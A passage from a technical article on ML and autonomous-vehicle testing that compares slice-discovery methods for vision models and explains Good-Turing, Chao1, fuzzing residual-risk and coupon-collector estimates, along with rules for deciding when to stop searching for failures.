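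The method also found weaknesses in three published models that detect or outline pedestrians. For a detector tested on BDD100K, the weakest of the top five slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the slices for two of the models. For the third, tested on railway scenes, age was a major weakness, but only 42% of the sampled "young" tags were correct, so someone should check that result by hand.

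Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the method with three that use no list. On the portraits, Domino's top group contained 64% of the classifier's errors and had a vague description. Spotlight's top group had an error rate of 92% but no description. The description from the third method, SVM-FD, mentioned hats but not the attributes that made the problem worse. None of the three groups overlapped much with the worst slices found using human labels.

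The complaint about vague descriptions is fair, and other researchers have found the same problem. The overlap scores are weaker evidence, because the reference slices came from the same list of attributes that the new method searches. Another method would score badly if it found a real failure outside that list. The new method's developers acknowledge that the other methods may have found such failures, that their own method cannot, and that the experts' list may be incomplete.

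Their approach suits an engineer who has to show that a vehicle works under stated conditions, but it can't show whether any conditions were left out. A reasonable list of factors would have omitted the horse tag, the padding and the chest drains. People found each of these by looking at images without a list. Once someone has named such a factor, it can go on the list and the fixed search can test it properly.

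### How to test a claimed discovery

Whether a method finds unlisted factors is an empirical question, and an experiment could settle it for a given model.

1. Before the search, engineers write down every factor they would test, with its values, and lock the list. They also ask a language model for additions, since general knowledge alone predicts many failures.
2. Two teams search the same data for the same number of hours. One uses the method, and the other looks through errors and heatmaps by hand. Without the second team, nobody could tell what the algorithm contributed.
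3. Independent judges compare the findings with the list, without knowing which team made them. A listed factor covers a finding only if someone writing tests from the list would have varied it. "Occlusion" would not cover umbrellas if every planned test used parked cars.
4. For findings that are not on the list, the judges search earlier publications and ask outside experts. This separates new factors from overlooked ones.
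5. People collect new images with and without each factor and measure the difference in accuracy. They should choose the images by eye, because retrieval with CLIP can inherit its blind spots. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* mentions CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour as one of the difficulties. Where possible, they should also change the factor alone, as Lapuschkin's team did by pasting the tag onto the Ferrari.

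Suppose the method returns 40 findings and the judges match 31 of them to the list. Tests on new images confirm four of the other nine, and the team working by hand also found two of those four. The method has added two factors that were not on the list and that the manual search missed. If an outside expert already knew about one of them, the method has found one overlooked factor and one new one.

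## Estimating what remains undiscovered and deciding when to stop

Suppose a company collects 400 failures of a detector in daily use, and its engineers sort them into 30 groups. They want to know how many kinds of failure they are missing and whether to keep looking. The rarest groups in the sample give evidence about the kinds that have not appeared. If every group had appeared at least ten times, a slightly rarer one would probably have appeared too. But if many groups appeared only once, the sample has probably missed others.

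### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Imagine collecting one more failure, the 401st. It belongs to a new group exactly when it is the only member of its group among all 401.
2. If the failures are independent samples from the same conditions, their order means nothing, and any of the 401 is equally likely to have come last.
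3. The probability that the last one is new is therefore the expected number of single-member groups among the 401, divided by 401.
4. The engineers have only 400 failures, so they use the single-member groups in those.

If n observed failures include f₁ groups that appeared only once, the estimated share of future failures from unseen groups is f₁/n. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language-model training, gives the identity behind this estimate. A group with probability p is absent from n samples and then appears in the next with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. The sum of this over all groups equals the expected number of groups that appear exactly once in n + 1 samples, divided by n + 1, however common or rare the groups are.

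If 12 of the 30 groups appeared once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%. If the detector fails in 0.5% of its encounters with objects, an unseen kind of failure occurs in 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.00015 of encounters, or about one in 6,700.

The 3% is uncertain because it rests on 12 groups. With f₂ for the number of groups that appeared twice, here 6, a standard approximation for the error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 1.2 percentage points. A share anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.4% would fit the counts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares its own method with a much more cautious limit, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any mix of groups:

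unseen share ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n).

With 400 failures and δ = 0.05, the limit is 28%. Reducing the added margin to three percentage points would take about 28,000 failures.

### A lower bound on the number of missing groups

The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of failures that unseen groups cause, but not the number of those groups. For that, ecologists use the Chao1 estimator, which puts the number of missing groups at

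(n − 1)/n · f₁²/(2f₂)

or more. In the example this is 399/400 × 144/12, or about 12, so there are at least about 42 groups in all.

The formula is a lower bound because a few rare groups can produce nearly the same counts in a sample as many rarer ones. Suppose that 22 groups each cause 0.5% of failures, another 150 each cause 0.01%, and five common groups cause the rest. A sample of 400 failures would typically contain about 30 groups, with 12 appearing once and 6 appearing twice, as in the example. Chao1 would again estimate 12 missing groups, but the true number would be about 147. The missing groups would still cause close to 3% of failures in total, so the Good-Turing estimate would be about right.

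A group that has appeared once may still offer too few examples for testing or training. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from unseen conditions to those with less data than a system needs. By the Good-Turing estimate, groups that appeared exactly once account for 2f₂/n of future failures, which is also 3% here. If the engineers want at least two examples of every group, about 6% of future failures will come from groups with fewer.

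### The same data with different groups

Suppose a second team sorts the same 400 failures more broadly, merging groups until only four have a single member. The estimate falls to 4/400, or 1%, and an unseen kind of failure now seems to occur once in 20,000 encounters instead of once in 6,700, even though the detector hasn't changed. If the team files a pedestrian hidden by an umbrella under "occlusion", umbrellas no longer count as a new kind of failure. Putting every failure in one group would give an estimate of zero, and giving each its own group would give 100%.

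Engineers therefore need to choose a rule for grouping failures before they count them. One sensible rule is to group two failures together if the same repair would address both. Reporting the estimate under a broader and a narrower grouping is also worthwhile.

Slice discovery methods are a poor source of these counts because their groups change with the settings and the embedding, and many of them, such as HiBug2, cannot return a group of one. Without single-member groups, the estimate would be zero whatever the detector's weaknesses. People therefore have to assign every failure to a group, and a failure that resembles no other gets a group of its own.

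### What the estimates assume

The estimates need failures that are independent samples from the conditions of use, people who notice the failures, and a world and model that stay the same. Searches and simulators break some of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Directed search | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples from the conditions of use | Broken, because the search favours places where it expects failures | Broken, unless the simulated scenes occur as often as in real use and include every factor |
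| People notice the failures | Usually holds, because an oracle checks each input | Usually holds, because the simulator records the true scene |
| The world and model stay the same | Holds if nobody retrains the model during the search | Holds in the simulator, but the real world changes |

A bandit algorithm that finds one misclassified white chihuahua then samples similar images. It soon has ten examples of that kind of failure, which no longer counts towards f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once. The estimate of how many kinds remain undiscovered therefore falls, even though that number hasn't changed. A team that uses a directed search to find failures should keep a separate random sample for estimating what is left.

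Data from real use can break the assumptions too. A car that drives past an odd sign once may record 30 failing frames, and an engineer who counts frames will treat the sign as a common problem. Counting encounters avoids this. Unnoticed failures, such as the hateful pages that a filter lets through, are harder to deal with, because an estimate based on complaints leaves out every kind of failure that nobody complains about.

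### Software testing as species discovery

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which a program generates millions of inputs to try to make other software crash. Ecologists estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the insects they catch. Böhme treats each input as a caught insect and each path through the software's code as a species. If no input has caused a crash so far, the first crash must come from a new path, so the probability that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the probability that it causes a crash.

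In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, without finding a crash:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that occurred once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths that occurred twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

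A tester without these estimates might have used the time since the last new path, which Böhme found could change by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute. That time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which wrongly suggests that discovery was speeding up.

However, the 98% estimate was too high. AFL had found about 5,100 paths after a day and 5,392 after a week, so the true share after a day was at most 95%. An overestimate is expected when Chao1 gives only a lower bound on the total. The estimates also cover only the inputs that AFL can generate.

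AFL directs its search by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this makes the chance of finding a given error rise over time, so estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who uses them to decide when to stop might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level they indicate. The paper proposes estimators that account for the rising chance of finding an error.

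The estimate can also be too high when several new things appear together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program. The number of code elements that have run only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of about 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that run at least one such element, which gives three out of 100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimator's.

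The same correction makes sense for vehicles. If a car misses a cyclist, misreads a sign and brakes late in a single encounter, an engineer estimating the chance that the next encounter brings something new should count the encounter once.

### Whether recorded driving contains every type of scenario

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model, the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of pictures. Here each picture is a type of driving scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking. The paper adds one imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and simulates random draws until every type has appeared.

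In simulations with 45 known types of highway scenario and one undiscovered type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, 46,561 samples were enough to observe every type in 99% of runs. A company that had recorded 50,000 scenarios could stop looking for types that common. If the undiscovered type made up one scenario in 100,000, the company would need 512,982. The frequencies of the known types were invented, but this hardly matters when the undiscovered type is much rarer than the others. The formula ln(100)/p, where p is the frequency of the undiscovered type, ignores the known types and gives 46,052 for the first case.

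The result means that such a type, if it existed, would have appeared with 99% probability. Hauer and colleagues instead interpret it as a 99% probability that no such type exists. The rule also applies to only one missing type at a time. Suppose 1,000 types each make up one scenario in 100,000. A collection of 50,000 scenarios would lack about 600 of these types, and the missing types would together account for 0.6% of traffic, or one scenario in 165. The Good-Turing estimate would reveal the problem, because about 300 of the types would appear exactly once, and 300/50,000 is also 0.6%.

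More data helps only if it comes from places where undiscovered scenarios occur. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in mountains. They do not address whether a vehicle handles each type of scenario safely, which requires separate tests.

### Rare events with a heavy tail

Fixing each failure as it appears works well only if a few kinds of failure cause most of the trouble. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imagined vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each meets about 1,000 surprises.

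The first vehicle is prone to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Testing reveals each kind about ten times, so the engineers can fix them all. The second is prone to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

Both vehicles have the same failure rate before the repairs, but their Good-Turing counts would differ. For the first vehicle, almost no kind of surprise would appear only once, so the unseen share is close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, giving an unseen share of 99%. The difference would already be visible after 100 million miles, when about 37 of the first vehicle's 100 surprises would be the only one of their kind, compared with nearly all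 of the second's.

Koopman expects real traffic to resemble the second case, with a heavy tail of individually rare events that are common in total. In his more recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that companies cannot catch them all, partly because the world keeps changing and partly because ordinary things combine in new ways. For example, a stop sign on a fixed post and one in a road worker's hand call for different behaviour. Robotaxi companies therefore have people who advise the vehicles remotely. This works when a vehicle detects that it needs help, but it would not request help with an unknown unknown, and Koopman thinks learned models tend to be overconfident in unusual situations.

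The counts also ignore severity. The 3% of failures from unseen groups could all be harmless, or could include the one that kills somebody.

### Stopping rules

Each rule for ending a search supports a different claim:

| Stop when | What the team can then say |
|---|---|
| The budget runs out | We found these failures |
| A directed search stops finding new groups | This method, with these features and this data, finds little more |
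| An upper limit on the Good-Turing estimate falls below a target | Under this grouping and in these conditions, unseen groups cause at most this share of failures |
| The sample reaches the coupon-collector size | Any single type at least this common would very probably have appeared |
| The system runs long enough without a harmful event | The event is rarer than the target rate, whatever its cause |

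The last rule needs no groups. Betschinske and colleagues apply it to automatic emergency braking, following an example in ISO 21448. The system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles drive 600 billion km a year and have 60,000 such collisions, the benchmark is one per 10 million km. Assuming that needless braking events are independent and occur at a constant rate, a system that only just met the benchmark would have a probability of e^(−d/B) of driving a distance d without one, where B is 10 million km. This probability falls to 5% at about 3B, so the system has to drive about 30 million km without braking needlessly.

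That distance covers causes nobody has listed, as long as the test drives resemble ordinary use. It becomes impractically long for highly automated vehicles, which may be benchmarked against fatal accidents. A software update also makes the earlier driving weaker evidence about the new version.

The Good-Turing rule takes less work, but the target should apply to an upper limit rather than the estimate. Twenty failures that all fall into two large groups give an estimate of zero, which does not justify stopping. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns of the same problem in a clustering algorithm that uses the estimate to decide when to stop restarting.

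A team that checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result also needs a Bonferroni correction, which replaces ln(4/δ) in the limit above with ln(4H/δ), where H is the number of checks. With 100 checks, the limit for the 400 failures rises from 28% to 39%.

Fuzzing researchers have proposed simpler rules for directed searches. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a campaign covers fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. This is a reasonable way to limit the cost of the next discovery, but it doesn't limit the risk in use. Another proposal is to wait until the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, when the bias from directed search is supposed to be small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage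 and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this against random fuzzing and artificial programs whose reachable code is known. The supporting theorem assumes that all species are equally common, which is false when the distribution has a heavy tail.

A team can also weigh the effort of continuing. If 3% of failures belong to kinds not yet seen, finding the next new kind should take about 33 more failures, or 6,700 encounters, and later ones will take longer.

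ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, which includes checking the estimate of remaining risk. For a fleet with 67,000 encounters a month, the estimate in the example predicts about ten failures in the first month from groups that had not appeared before release. Thirty such failures would mean that the estimate was too low or that conditions had changed, and the team should start searching again.
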